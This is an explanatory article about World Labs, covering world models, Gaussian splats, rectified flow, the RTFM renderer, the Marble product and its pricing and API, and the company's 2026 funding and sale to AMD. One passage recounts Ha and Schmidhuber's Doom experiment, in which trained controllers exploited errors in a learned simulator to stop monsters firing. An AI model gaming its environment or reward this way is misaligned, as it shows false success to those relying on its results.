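# World Labs' $1 billion funding round of February 2026, the world models it paid for, and the company's sale to AMD

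## What a world model is and how a 3D scene is stored

World Labs is an AI company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024 and ran as chief executive. In February 2026 it raised $1 billion from investors including the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia (Reuters, *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding*, 2026). Seven months later AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in stock (Lilly, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*, 2026). AMD completed the purchase in November.

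World Labs builds world models, AI models that represent an environment and can generate it or predict how it changes or looks from another position. Li calls the larger goal spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, generate, reason about and act in three-dimensional space.

### World models

In the strict sense, a world model takes the state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state or the next view. For a robot arm beside a cup on a table, the state is everything true of the scene at that moment, such as the cup's position and weight and the arm's speed. Given that state and the action "push left", the model should predict the state a fraction of a second later, with the cup a little further left or lying on its side.

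Roboticists draw this as a loop. An agent (a person, a robot, a program) acts, and the action changes the state. The agent then gets an observation, such as a camera image, which shows only part of the state, and uses it to pick its next action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, this setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Partial observability matters for a company that turns photographs into places, because a photograph is an observation that shows only part of the state, which here is the room.

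World Labs' essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik's suggestion in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. Neural networks that predict an environment's next input from earlier inputs and actions date from the 1980s, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists more than a dozen early examples. In 1990, Schmidhuber paired a controller with a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) that predicted the world. Also in 1990, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, by Thrun, Möller and Linden, used the term in its title and tested its method on a robotics task and on balancing a pole.

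The paper that made the idea popular in modern deep learning came much later. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent out of three parts. The first network compresses each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, $z$. The second, a recurrent network with memory $h$, predicts the next list from the current one and the chosen action $a$:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

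The predictor's output is a probability distribution, since the same action can have several outcomes. The third part, the controller, picks the actions and has only about a thousand adjustable numbers. In a car-racing game, a controller that received only the compressed frame averaged 632 points over 100 trials, and its car wobbled and ran off the track on sharper corners. When Ha and Schmidhuber also gave it the predictor's memory, it averaged 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game.

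Ha and Schmidhuber's second experiment, the one that matters for robots, trained a controller to dodge fireballs in a version of the shooter Doom. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, trained the predictor on them, and then trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's simulation of the game. In the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 that count as success.

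At first, though, some controllers learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, which exploited errors in the model and was useless in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model's predictions more random, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, where the model is almost deterministic, controllers lasted 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 inside the model but 193 in the game, slightly worse than random play. At 1.15, they lasted 918 steps inside the model and 1,092 in the game. A high score in simulation therefore may not carry over to the real task, and making the simulation less predictable can help. Anyone who sells generated worlds for training robots faces the same problem.

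Later researchers kept the term but changed what the model outputs. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces the work from Ha and Schmidhuber through PlaNet and Dreamer, which plan or learn inside a compressed state much as the 2018 agent did, to Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates an interactive video environment. People in computer vision, robotics and video generation also adopted the term for their own systems. Yann LeCun, another prominent advocate of world models, wants them to predict compressed representations rather than pixels. By 2026, "world model" could mean a video generator that produces beautiful but physically impossible flames or a physics engine that simulates real combustion.

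### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs' answer to the muddle is to sort world models by which piece of the loop they output.

A renderer outputs observations, meaning pixels for people to look at. Genie 3, for example, generates video frames in real time as a user moves around. A renderer doesn't need to contain any explicit 3D structure, so a city can look flawless from a drone's height but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

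A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that hold up under inspection and that another program can compute with. This category includes the physics engines that engineers use to train robots. World Labs also puts its first product, Marble, in this category because it turns text, images or video into a 3D environment and exports collision geometry along with the visuals.

A planner outputs actions. Vision-language-action models are the usual example: they take a camera image and an instruction and return a robot's next movement.

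World Labs calls the simulator the linchpin of the three because the other two outputs follow from structure. A model that has the shape, material and weight of a cup can compute what the cup looks like from behind and what happens when a gripper closes on it. A picture of the cup doesn't provide enough information for either. The company concedes that simulators also present the hard problems. 3D data with geometry and material labels is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. Generated geometry can also look right while its surfaces pass through each other or its scale is off, which makes the results of any physics simulation run on it meaningless.

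The argument is reasonable, but it also suits World Labs, whose product exports geometry. Two examples count against it. The same essay mentions robotics labs that have used a pretrained video renderer as the backbone for predicting the world and a robot's actions together, which seems to turn a renderer into a planner without an explicit simulator. And the Doom agent learned to dodge fireballs in the real game from a model that represented each frame with just 64 numbers and no geometry. Doom is a simple game, and 64 numbers are unlikely to be enough to describe a kitchen. Still, "state" does not have to mean explicit 3D shapes, though World Labs is betting that it should for most uses.

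Marble also doesn't quite fit the category, because it produces the environment and a collision surface but needs a separate physics engine to simulate what moves and how.

### Point clouds, meshes and splats

A model that outputs a scene as geometry has to store the scene in some format. Three formats recur in World Labs' work.

A point cloud is a list of positions in space, usually with a colour for each. It is the easiest of the three to get. Structure-from-motion software, which works out where a set of photographs was taken from, produces a sparse point cloud as a by-product. Point clouds are good for recording where surfaces are but bad for viewing, because points have no size and gaps appear between them as the camera moves closer.

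A mesh joins points into triangles. It stores the corner positions and a list of which three corners make up each triangle, usually with an image wrapped over the surface for colour. Games, design software and robot simulators use meshes because graphics chips draw triangles very fast and a physics engine can test a mesh's definite surface for collisions. Meshes are less suited to things without a clean surface, such as leaves, hair and smoke, which take a huge number of triangles or many workarounds.

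3D Gaussian splats are the newest of the three. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues introduced them in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). The scene becomes a few million small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, each densest in the middle and fading outwards as a Gaussian (a 3D bell curve):

$$G(x) = e^{-\frac{1}{2}x^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x}$$

Here $x$ is the offset from the blob's centre and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that sets its size, stretch and tilt. A long thin splat can represent a twig, and a wide flat one can represent part of a bare wall. The file holds 59 numbers for each splat: a position (3), a scale along each axis (3), a rotation (4), an opacity (1) and a colour (48). The colour takes 48 numbers because it changes with viewing direction, which lets splats reproduce the sheen on varnished wood.

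Kerbl and colleagues find these numbers by repeated adjustment. They start with one splat at each structure-from-motion point, render the scene from the position of a real photograph, compare the two images, and adjust every number slightly to reduce the difference. Every hundred rounds, they add splats where the scene appears to lack detail, by copying small ones and splitting big ones in two, and delete any that have become nearly transparent.

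To draw a pixel, the renderer takes all the splats that overlap it, sorted from front to back, and blends them:

$$C = \sum_{i} c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

$C$ is the pixel's final colour, $c_i$ is the colour of splat $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. The product on the right includes every splat in front of splat $i$ and gives the share of light that passes through them.

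If a red splat with opacity 0.6 sits in front of a blue splat with opacity 0.5, the red splat contributes 0.6 of the pixel's color because nothing blocks it. It lets 0.4 through, and the blue splat contributes half of that, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The remaining 0.2 comes from the background. If the background is white, the pixel is pinkish red. If the blue splat is in front instead, blue contributes 0.5, red contributes 0.3, and the background still contributes 0.2, so the pixel is violet. The renderer must therefore sort the splats by depth. Kerbl and colleagues made the renderer fast by dividing the screen into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, sorting once for the whole image, and stopping work on each pixel once it is effectively opaque.

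The speed is the main selling point. The best method for image quality at the time, Mip-NeRF360, stores a scene inside a neural network and has to query that network many times for every pixel. On that method's own test scenes, Kerbl and colleagues compared the two:

| | 3D Gaussian splats | Mip-NeRF360 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fit a scene | about 42 minutes | 48 hours |
| Frames drawn per second | 134 | 0.06 |
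| Image error score (PSNR, higher is better) | 27.21 | 27.69 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM, higher is better) | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| Storage | 734 MB | 8.6 MB |

Quality is roughly equal. Splats render about 2,000 times faster but take up about 85 times the space, so file size is a problem for anyone who wants to send a splat scene to a phone.

Splats have another drawback that matters more for simulation. A cloud of translucent blobs has no surface, so a dropped ball has nothing definite to land on and a robot gripper has nothing to close on. This is why Marble outputs a mesh for collisions as well as splats for viewing, and why World Labs' site has a tool for converting splats into meshes for games.

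### What one photograph leaves out

Novel view synthesis means drawing a scene from a camera pose (a position and direction) that no input photograph was taken from. Splats are designed for this task, and researchers also use it to score them. Kerbl and colleagues held back every eighth photograph of each scene, fitted the splats to the rest, and measured how closely the drawn views matched the held-back photographs.

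When photographs cover a scene from all around, finding the splats is a fitting problem, and the photographs constrain them tightly. A single photograph leaves far more possibilities open, because each pixel fixes a direction from the camera but not a distance. A wardrobe one metre wide and two metres away covers the same pixels as one two metres wide and four metres away. Even a flat sheet of splats carrying a copy of the photograph, placed just in front of the lens, would reproduce the photograph perfectly, though it would be useless from any other angle. *Terra* (2025), a paper on a world model that works directly in 3D, describes the general problem that turning a 3D scene into an image discards depth and pose. The photograph also leaves out parts of the scene, such as the back of the wardrobe and the other half of the room.

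Splat fitting cannot supply information missing from the photographs. Kerbl and colleagues found that even with many photographs, leaving out a range of viewing angles could produce completely wrong base colours. To prevent this, they had to introduce the direction-dependent part of the colour gradually.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the September announcement of the company's newest model, shows how the model invents less of a scene as it gets more photographs. The task is to produce an aerial view of a property from pictures taken on the ground. Given one photograph of the garden, the model gets the garden right and makes up the rest. With a second, it also gets the cottage next to the garden right, but still invents the main house. With a third, the whole scene matches the real place. The examples show that "reconstructing" a scene from one image is mostly generating it. The company picked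 them, however, so they are little evidence of how often three photographs are enough.

### Generating the missing part

A model therefore has to invent a plausible back for the wardrobe. If the back could be plain wood or painted white, a good generative model picks one. Training a network to output its single best guess works badly, because the guess with the smallest average error is a blur halfway between the two.

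Diffusion models do this by learning to remove noise. During training, engineers gradually add random noise to a clean image until it is unrecognisable, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. Different starting noise leads to a different image. If the network also receives a photograph and a camera pose, it can learn to produce images that fit them.

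Atlas uses a version called rectified flow, which Liu, Gong and Liu introduced in *Flow Straight and Fast* (2022). Its noising rule is a straight line:

$$X_t = tX_1 + (1-t)X_0$$

$X_0$ is noise, $X_1$ is a real image, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. (Some papers run $t$ the other way, from image to noise, as *Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) points out.) If a pixel's true brightness is 0.8 and its starting noise is −0.4, its value at $t = 0.25$ is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and its value at $t = 0.5$ is 0.2. The direction of travel, $X_1 - X_0$, is 1.2 the whole way.

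That direction is what the network learns to predict. It receives the half-noised image $X_t$ and the time $t$, without the two endpoints, and training pushes its answer $v$ towards the true direction by shrinking the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|(X_1 - X_0) - v(X_t, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

The paths between many pairs of noise and image pass through the same halfway point, so the network's best prediction there is the average of their directions. To generate an image, the model starts from fresh noise and follows $v$ in small steps until $t$ reaches 1.

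This also explains why a single step fails at first. At $t = 0$ the input is pure noise and contains no hint of which image it belongs to, so the average direction points at the average of all the training images, which is the blur again. After a few small steps, the half-formed image narrows down the options, and the path bends towards one of them. Liu and colleagues straighten these bends with a method called reflow. They run the trained model, record which noise ended up as which image, and train a new model on those pairs. The new paths are nearly straight, so they can be covered in very few steps, sometimes one. Each step is a full pass through a large network, so using fewer steps makes the product faster and cheaper. World Labs says its diffusion approach lets it trade speed against quality by changing the number of steps.

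The other idea inside Atlas comes from language models. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time and conditions each element on the ones before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A chatbot does this with fragments of words. Video suits the method too, because its frames already come in order, as *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025) observes. The two ideas can be combined. In Atlas, the sequence consists of items such as images and depth maps, each tied to a camera pose, and the model produces them one after another, making each by removing noise.

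A model that works this way uses each output as input, so mistakes can build up. If a door comes out slightly crooked in one view, the model draws on that crooked door when it generates the next. The model can also take only a limited stretch of the sequence into account at once, called its context. If a camera wanders through a house and returns to the kitchen after the first views have dropped out of the context, the model may generate a different kitchen. A kitchen saved as splats stays where it was, but storing it takes a few hundred megabytes.

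## The company's founding and first research, 2024 to October 2025

In its first two years, World Labs tried both storing a scene and generating it frame by frame. Its founders had already worked on parts of each approach.

### The founders

Li started World Labs with three other computer vision researchers: Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner.

Li, a Stanford professor, became known for ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. In 2010 she turned it into an annual competition in which research groups tested their programs on the same pictures. Two years later a neural network called AlexNet beat every earlier result by a wide margin, which Fortune (2025) describes as the moment the field realised that deep learning worked. Neural networks were decades old by then, and much of what had changed was the amount of data. That history is relevant to World Labs because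 good 3D data is still scarce.

Mildenhall is the first author of the 2020 paper on neural radiance fields (NeRF), the method that Mip-NeRF360, the slow rival to splats, later built on. A NeRF's network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density, which measures how strongly whatever is at that point blocks light. To draw a pixel, a program follows a ray out from the camera, queries the network at many points along it, and turns each density $\sigma_i$ into an opacity:

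$$\alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the length of ray that the sample covers. Empty air has a density of 0, so its opacity is 0. A density of 20 per metre over 5 centimetres gives an opacity of 0.63. The program then blends the colours from front to back with the same formula as for splats.

A NeRF needs many photographs. Mildenhall also co-wrote ReconFusion, which uses a diffusion model to make up for missing photographs. Rubloff, in *World Labs Shows First Demos*, counts it among the founders' most relevant earlier work. World Labs set out to do something similar with a single picture.

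Lassner had built Pulsar, a renderer that predates Gaussian splatting and draws a scene as many small spheres. Johnson did his PhD in Li's lab, worked on style transfer (for example, redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting) and became a professor at the University of Michigan. In *What's In a World?*, Casado and Wang (2024) argued that nobody had built a true 3D world model because doing so required advances in data, graphics and AI together, and that the four founders together covered all three fields. Casado and Wang are partners at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had just co-led the investment, so their praise was to be expected, but the founders' research records support it.

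### The first $230 million

Accounts of when the company began differ slightly. Casado and Wang write that Li approached them in 2023. Rubloff writes in *World Labs Announced* that the company existed by early January 2024, while the Financial Times reported that Li created it in April. According to that report, which OODA Loop reproduced, World Labs had raised money twice by July. The second round raised about $100 million, and investors valued the company at more than $1 billion.

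World Labs came out of stealth on 13 September 2024 and announced that it had raised $230 million in total. Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures led the funding, and the venture arms of AMD, Intel and Nvidia also invested, according to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024). AMD was therefore a shareholder two years before it bought the company. Foley &amp; Lardner's *Foley Represents NEA as Co-Lead Investor in Funding for AI Startup* also names Adobe Ventures, Databricks Ventures, the Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and the actor Ashton Kutcher as investors.

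World Labs declined to give a valuation, so the $1 billion valuation comes only from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times. If that figure is right, investors were paying for the founders, since the company had 20 employees and no product.

Li told Reuters that the company would train "large world models" on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The models would use the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and other elements she did not specify. She argued that generated images and videos don't convey enough of how a 3D world is built, and she made this case at length in an essay in November 2025. Casado and Wang expected the first uses to be in design, games, visual effects and virtual reality. They expected robotics to come later, once the hardware had caught up.

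### Generating Worlds, December 2024

World Labs released its first public result, *Generating Worlds* (2024), on 2 December. The system turned one image into a 3D scene that users could explore in a web browser, moving with the keyboard and looking around with the mouse. The system generated everything outside the original image. World Labs showed it working on photographs and on paintings, including Van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night*.

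The company said this differed from a video generator because it predicted the 3D scene itself, while most generative models predict pixels, according to the Chinese technology outlet Quantum Bit. The scene stayed the same when the visitor looked away and back. The browser could draw it in real time from any permitted position, and could add camera effects such as a shallow depth of field because it had the distance to each object.

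The Decoder's *AI startup creates walkable 3D worlds from single photos, with limitations* reports that visitors to World Labs' demo scenes could move only a few virtual metres before hitting an invisible barrier, and that objects sometimes merged into each other. The company released only its own demo scenes, with no benchmark results and no software that outsiders could run on their own pictures. The demos showed that the method could work on images the company had picked, but outsiders could not tell how often it failed on others.

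World Labs didn't explain how it stored the scenes either. *Game Worlds on Tap*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, described the output as a mesh, but Rubloff, who runs a news site about radiance fields, tried the demos and occasionally glimpsed Gaussian splats in them. Splats seem more likely, since the company's next release exported them.

Google's Genie 2, announced at about the same time, generated each video frame from the earlier frames and the player's key presses, so a single network handled both graphics and physics. Its worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, while World Labs' scenes stayed consistent indefinitely but were static until a developer added physics and characters with other software. *Game Worlds on Tap* judged the World Labs approach more cumbersome for making a game, though it gave developers more control.

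### Generating Bigger and Better Worlds, September 2025

World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (16 September 2025) introduced a limited beta of Marble. Users could now start from a text prompt or their own image, and the scenes were larger than before, with cleaner geometry and a wider range of styles, from cartoons to realistic interiors.

The more useful change was that users could export a scene as Gaussian splats and put it in their own projects. World Labs also offered Spark, an open-source library that draws splats inside Three.js, a widely used toolkit for 3D graphics on the web. Because the user's device draws the splats, exploring a finished scene uses none of World Labs' computing power.

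Each generated scene was still about the size of a room. To build anything larger, users had to generate several rooms and join them, which World Labs presented as an early look at what was possible. The model also generated surroundings much better than central objects such as people and animals.

World Labs offered its own sample scenes and a few quotations from users, identified by initials, as evidence of quality. One user said that work that used to take weeks or months now took minutes. Another was importing Marble scenes into a game project by hand because there was no API (a way for other software to call the model directly) yet. This is decent evidence of demand, but World Labs gave no measurements of the geometry's accuracy.

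### RTFM, October 2025

On 16 October, a month after the beta, World Labs previewed its Real-Time Frame Model in *RTFM* (2025), with a demo that anyone could try in a browser. The model takes one or more images of a place and generates video of it as the user moves the camera. It does not store a 3D scene, either as splats or as a mesh. The company calls it a learned renderer, meaning that a network trained on a large amount of video does the job that graphics software normally does.

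RTFM is an autoregressive diffusion transformer, so it produces frames one after another and makes each by removing noise. What ties a new frame to the earlier ones is attention, the central operation of a transformer. The model cuts frames into small pieces called tokens. For every token $j$ in the earlier frames, it computes two lists of numbers, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Every token in the new frame gets a query $q$. The model compares the query with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values:

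$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each key. If the new token covers the edge of a kitchen table, its query should match the keys of tokens that showed the same table from other viewpoints, and the values of those tokens then have the most influence on what the model draws. The saved keys and values, known as the KV cache, are the nearest thing RTFM has to a 3D scene. The model learned to draw reflections and shadows from its training videos, without any programmed rules for light.

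The difficulty is the number of comparisons. If each frame has $T$ tokens and the model attends to $n$ earlier frames, generating a new frame takes about $nT^2$ comparisons, and $n$ grows the longer someone explores. World Labs estimated that simply applying current video models to 4K video at 60 frames per second would require generating more than 100,000 tokens a second, or about 1,700 per frame. After an hour, the model would have to attend to 216,000 earlier frames, with about 360 million tokens in total. The company called this neither feasible nor economically viable on current hardware.

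The usual workaround is to keep only the most recent frames. This caps the resources needed but brings back the problem of the changing kitchen.

World Labs' solution was to give every frame a camera pose and use the poses to decide which frames the model gets. It works roughly like this:

1. The system starts with the input images, each filed under the position and direction of its camera.
2. The user moves, which sets the pose of the next frame.
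3. The system looks through the stored frames for ones with nearby poses, whenever they date from.
4. Only those frames go into the model's context.
5. The model generates the new frame from them and from the requested pose.
6. The new frame joins the store under its own pose, ready for later use.

Suppose someone looks around a kitchen, spends ten minutes upstairs and returns. A model that keeps only the latest frames in its context now has only frames from upstairs. RTFM has the earlier kitchen frames in its context, because it selects frames with camera poses near the current one. World Labs calls this method context juggling.

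The computation for each new frame stays bounded because the number of retrieved frames, $K$, can stay the same as the store grows. Each new frame then takes about $KT^2$ comparisons, whether in the first minute or the tenth hour. World Labs did not give $K$ in the announcement, but if it were 20, attention after an hour of 60-frame-per-second video would take about 10,800 times fewer comparisons than with all 216,000 frames. The store and the search through it keep growing, but they need few resources by comparison, since a pose is only a few numbers and the frames that aren't retrieved never pass through the network.

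This, together with a model the company had slimmed down for speed, let RTFM run at interactive frame rates on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes two systems from other groups, WorldMem and Context-as-Memory, that also keep a bank of past frames and choose among them by geometry, such as how much their fields of view overlap. Overlap matters because two cameras can be half a metre apart with a wall between them, in which case a frame from one is little help in generating the view from the other. World Labs said only that RTFM retrieves "nearby" frames.

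The company's claim that users can interact with RTFM forever and the world will "never be forgotten" goes further than the method guarantees. Retrieval supplies the model with relevant earlier frames, but no stored geometry forces it to draw something consistent with them. If the model invents a door in the kitchen wall, for example, the door will appear on the hallway side only if the system retrieves the kitchen frames when the user reaches the hallway and the model works out where the door belongs. A mistake in a stored frame can also recur every time the system retrieves that frame. An obvious test would be to walk a long loop, return to the starting pose and measure how much the first and last images differ, but World Labs published no such figures with the demo.

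The word "interact" also overstates what users could do in RTFM, since they could only move the camera. World Labs listed moving objects and letting users affect the world as future work. Ten months earlier, Genie 2 already responded to a player's actions, although its worlds lasted about a minute.

### Storing the scene or generating every frame

By late 2025 World Labs had working versions of two quite different products. Marble did the heavy computation once and gave the user a file. RTFM had to run on a data-centre chip for as long as someone was exploring a scene, and it produced no geometry to edit, export or test for collisions.

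The company made a long-term case for RTFM, citing the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human design. Splats and meshes are human designs, and a system that learns from ordinary video has far more training data available than one that needs 3D data. These are good reasons to expect models like RTFM to improve, but they are less useful to a game developer who needs a room that a character can walk around in this year, or to an engineer who needs a floor for a simulated robot to stand on.

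Developers can also combine the two. InSpatio's open-source frame model, InSpatio-WorldFM, anchors the scene with a quick 3D reconstruction and takes the detail from reference frames. In September 2026, Johnson explained in TWIML AI Podcast's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026) why the field still had no established method.

World Labs chose to sell the stored scenes first. It opened Marble to the public four weeks after the RTFM preview and did not release Frameboy, a successor to RTFM, until November 2026.

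## Marble and the World API, November 2025 to January 2026

Marble was the product World Labs was selling when it raised $1 billion in February 2026. The company opened it to everyone on 12 November 2025, and on 21 January 2026 it added the World API, which lets other companies build Marble into their own software. Li told Lenny's Podcast (2025) at the launch that the World Labs team had about 30 people, mostly researchers and research engineers.

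The September beta accepted a text prompt or an image. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) announced a release that also accepted several images, a short video or a rough 3D layout, and that let users edit a world, enlarge it or join it to others.

### From a prompt to a finished world

For a game designer who wants a farmhouse kitchen, the quickest way to start is with a sentence or a single picture, but Marble then generates everything the prompt leaves out. For more control, the designer can supply several pictures labeled front, back, left and right, and Marble fills in the parts between them. The pictures can come from an image generator. The designer can also use photographs or a video of a real kitchen, but World Labs promises only a world with "elements of the real-world space", so the result may not be an accurate copy.

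Marble turns any of these inputs into a panorama, a single image that covers every direction from one point. Changes are cheapest at this stage. The designer selects part of the panorama and describes the change in words. One of World Labs' launch examples replaces all the counters in a kitchen with black granite.

Marble then builds the 3D world from the panorama, either as a quick draft or at full quality. The table gives World Labs' time estimates from its July 2026 documentation, along with prices in credits. On the cheapest paid plan, a thousand credits cost a dollar. The draft and mesh prices are for the API.

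| Step | Estimated time | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama from text or one image | 30 seconds | 80 |
| Panorama from several images or a video | 2 minutes | 100 |
| Change to the panorama | 20 seconds | 150 |
| Draft world | 20 seconds | 150 |
| Full world | 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| Enlargement of a world | 5 minutes | 2,000 |
| High-quality mesh | up to 1 hour | 3,500 |

Editing the panorama cost 50 credits at launch. World Labs tripled the price three weeks later, when it moved to a better editing model, according to its *Release notes*.

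The middle of a Marble world usually looks better than its edges. World Labs acknowledged at launch that the far corner of a room or the back of a table may be less crisp, and that some regions have visible errors. A designer can select a weak region and have Marble add detail there. The same tool can enlarge a kitchen, for example by adding a pantry beyond the door.

For anything much larger, the designer generates several worlds and arranges them by hand in what World Labs calls composer mode. The company's example is a long train. A week after the launch, World Labs changed how its editor draws splats so that the editor could handle much larger combinations.

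### Chisel

Chisel, an experimental mode World Labs released for advanced users, lets the designer first build a room from plain boxes and flat surfaces or import existing 3D models. Placing a door two metres to the left of the stove is easier this way than in words. The designer then writes a text prompt describing how everything should look, and Marble generates a detailed world that follows the layout.

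The layout controls the structure and the prompt controls the style, so the designer can change one without changing the other. In one of World Labs' examples, a few blocks and walls become an art museum with wooden floors, paintings and curving sculptures. Imported objects get the new style too, so a modern chair placed in a medieval hall should look medieval.

This suits game developers, who often test a level with grey boxes before artists work on it. They can settle the size of a room and the position of its doors, then try several styles without retesting the layout. World Labs published no measurements of how closely the finished walls follow the boxes.

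### What World Labs disclosed about the method

World Labs has said little about the model inside Marble. TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models* (2025) noted during the beta that the company had not disclosed the architecture, and the launch announcement did not disclose it either.

World Labs' price list, *Pricing*, is the most informative public document. It explains that the API makes a 3D world from a panorama, which it generates first if the customer hasn't supplied one. The company charges for the two steps separately. Chisel layouts also go through a panorama, since the July documentation says how long it takes to make one from a 3D structure.

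World Labs' documentation index includes an API function that turns a depth panorama, in which each pixel records a distance, into a colour one. Marble could therefore turn Chisel's boxes into a panorama by measuring the distance from a central point to the boxes in every direction, then generating a colour image that fits those distances. World Labs has not confirmed this.

The panorama step probably also explains why quality drops away from the starting viewpoint. The panorama that Marble exported at launch was 2,560 pixels wide. For a surface at distance $r$ from the centre, each pixel covers a width of about

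$$\frac{2\pi r}{2560}$$

That comes to 2.5 millimetres at one metre and 12 millimetres at five. If the player crosses the kitchen and looks closely at a wall five metres from the starting point, the panorama contains very little detail for that wall. It contains nothing for the back of the table. The model might use a sharper panorama internally than the one it exports, but that still would not show the back of the table.

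Li told Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts Lenny's Podcast, that the dots that appear before a world fills in are a visual effect her engineers added to lead people into the scene. She said they had nothing to do with the model. Rachitsky had told her he loved the dots because they gave him a glimpse of what the model was doing.

### Exports, physics and movement

Once the kitchen is ready, the designer can download it as splats, a mesh or a video. At launch, World Labs listed a full splat file with about 2 million splats and a lighter one with about 500,000. Splats are the most faithful version of a Marble world, and they work in tools such as Unreal Engine, Unity and Blender, though some tools need a plug-in.

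The meshes come in two grades. The collider mesh stops characters from walking through walls. It has 100,000 to 200,000 triangles and takes up 3 or 4 megabytes, and World Labs advises against showing it to players. The high-quality mesh comes in two versions, one with about 600,000 triangles and an image wrapped over them, and one with about a million triangles and a colour stored at each corner. At launch, each user could request only four high-quality meshes an hour.

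World Labs' *Mesh export* warns that even the better mesh can have holes, uneven surfaces and stray floating blobs, especially around thin structures, glass, reflections, sky and anything the input pictures didn't cover well. For the cleanest look, the company recommends using the splats instead.

Size was another problem, because World Labs did not begin scaling its exports to real-world units until 1 January 2026, seven weeks after the launch, and even then the scale was only approximate. A game designer can resize a kitchen by eye, but approximate dimensions are a problem for an architect or for anyone testing whether a robot's arm can reach the shelf.

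*Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the consistent geometry of Marble's scenes but pointed out that the objects in them are static, so nothing in the kitchen moves. Physics still has to come from other software. If the designer wants a mug that a player can pick up, in practice they have to add it as a separate object. James C. Kane's browser game *The Shadow of the Czar* does this, placing ordinary 3D props inside Marble scenes.

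Marble can add movement to an exported video. The user sets a camera path, and an "enhance" option cleans up errors and adds effects such as chimney smoke, flames or flowing water. The movement exists only in the video, not in the saved world. World Labs described interactive worlds as a future opportunity. On the podcast Latent Space, Li and Johnson discussed attaching physical properties to the splats as one possible route.

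### Plans and rights

*Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* lists four plans at launch. The cost per world in this table is for a subscriber who uses the whole monthly allowance on basic worlds.

| Plan | Price per month | Worlds | Cost per world | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 4 | – | Text, one image or a panorama as input; no exports |
| Standard | $20 | 12 | $1.67 | Several images, video or Chisel as input; editing; splats and collider meshes |
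| Pro | $35 | 25 | $1.40 | Enlarging worlds, enhanced video, high-quality meshes |
| Max | $95 | 75 | $1.27 | Higher volume |

More careful work uses up the allowance faster. In an example from World Labs' *Subscriptions & billing*, a world made from several images, edited twice and enlarged once costs 3,900 credits, against 1,580 for a basic world. A Pro subscriber who made every world this way would get about ten a month, at $3.50 each, instead of 25. Unused monthly credits expire.

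World Labs' documents conflict on whether Standard subscribers may use their worlds commercially. Under the *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on the day of the API launch, the company keeps the rights to worlds made with free accounts and allows only non-commercial use of them. Upgrading later doesn't change the status of existing worlds. Customers on any paid plan, explicitly including Standard, own their worlds and may use them commercially. But *Exporting from Marble* lists commercial rights as a benefit of the Pro plan.

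The terms also let World Labs train its models on users' inputs and outputs, and only paying customers can opt out. Customers may not use the service for competitive analysis or benchmarking, which discourages outsiders from measuring how good Marble is.

### The World API and the cost of 100 worlds

Until January, anyone who wanted a Marble world had to make it on World Labs' website. With the API, an interior design app can offer its own "walk into this room" button and use Marble to generate the room. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) lists text, one or more images, panoramas and video as inputs.

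The developer's program sends World Labs' server a secret key, the name of a model and a prompt, such as "A mystical forest with glowing mushrooms", the example in World Labs' *Quickstart*. If the prompt consists of several photographs, the program can give an angle for each, with 0 degrees for the front and 180 for the back. The server immediately returns a job number, and the program checks repeatedly until the world is ready, which takes about five minutes.

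The program then receives links to the files:

- the splats in three sizes, the smallest with 100,000 splats for weak devices
- the collider mesh
- the panorama
- a thumbnail and a caption written by AI
- a page for viewing the world in Marble

It also gets two numbers, one for converting the scene to metres and one for the height of the ground.

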